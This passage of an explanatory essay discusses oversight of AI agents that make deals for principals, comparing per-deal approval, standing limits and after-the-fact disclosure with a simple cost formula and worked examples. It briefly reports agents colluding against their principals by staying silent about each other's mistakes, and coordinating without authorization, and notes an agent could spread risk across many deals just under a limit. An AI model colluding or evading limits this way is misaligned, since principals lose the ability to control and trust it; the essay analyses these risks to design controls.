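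Not every loss to an outsider counts against a deal. When Rebecca and Christopher redirect their gifts to Oxfam, the two campaigns they would have funded lose $1,000 each, but neither was entitled to the money. Buyers aren't entitled to a low price either, though they are entitled to have sellers compete for their business. So to tell whether a deal is collusion, someone has to decide what the outsiders had a right to expect.

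Agents can also collude against their own principals, as when two agents that should report each other's mistakes both stay silent. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had coordinated without authorization.

### Approval, standing limits and disclosure

A principal can approve each deal, set limits within which the agent may deal alone, or let the agent act and report afterwards.

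| | Speed | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval for each deal** | Slow, and offers may lapse | Strongest, if people read what they approve |
| **Standing limits** | Fast within the limits | Depends on how well people foresaw the risks |
| **Disclosure afterwards** | Fast | Only over future deals and those people can still undo |

Let *q* be the chance that the principal would reject a deal after reading it, *L* the loss from a deal the principal would have rejected, and *c* the cost of a review, including the offers that lapse while the agent waits. If reviewers catch every bad deal, approval is worthwhile when

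*qL* > *c*

With a 5% chance of rejection and a cost of $10 per review, the threshold is $200. The principal could let the agent make deals that risk less than that and review the rest. But an agent that made 100 deals just under the limit would put nearly $20,000 at risk, so the principal should limit the total too. The principal should also exclude some subjects, such as rights that may not be sold, however little money is involved.

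Disclosure works well if the principal can reverse a bad deal. Suppose a daily report lets the charity's staff cancel a bad $200 order for a $20 fee. The expected loss per order falls from $10 to $1, though staff must also spend time reading the report. Disclosure would help the trust much less, because a report in September can't restore the flooding lost over the summer.

Asking people to approve everything may give them less control than it seems to, because someone who gets 100 requests a day may well stop reading them. Askell and Carlsmith consider it a fault to check in more often than necessary on simple tasks. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI wants its models to check when a person might regret a request on reflection. An agent could therefore decide on its own to postpone the flood bank's opening by a few days and report it that evening, but ask the trustees before giving up the season.

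None of these controls protects the buyers in the pricing game, because the sellers' principals would probably approve higher prices. To protect the buyers, somebody who doesn't profit from the deal has to be able to see it. A platform could keep the agents' private messages and let a competition authority inspect them, though the inspectors would then also see honest traders' secrets.
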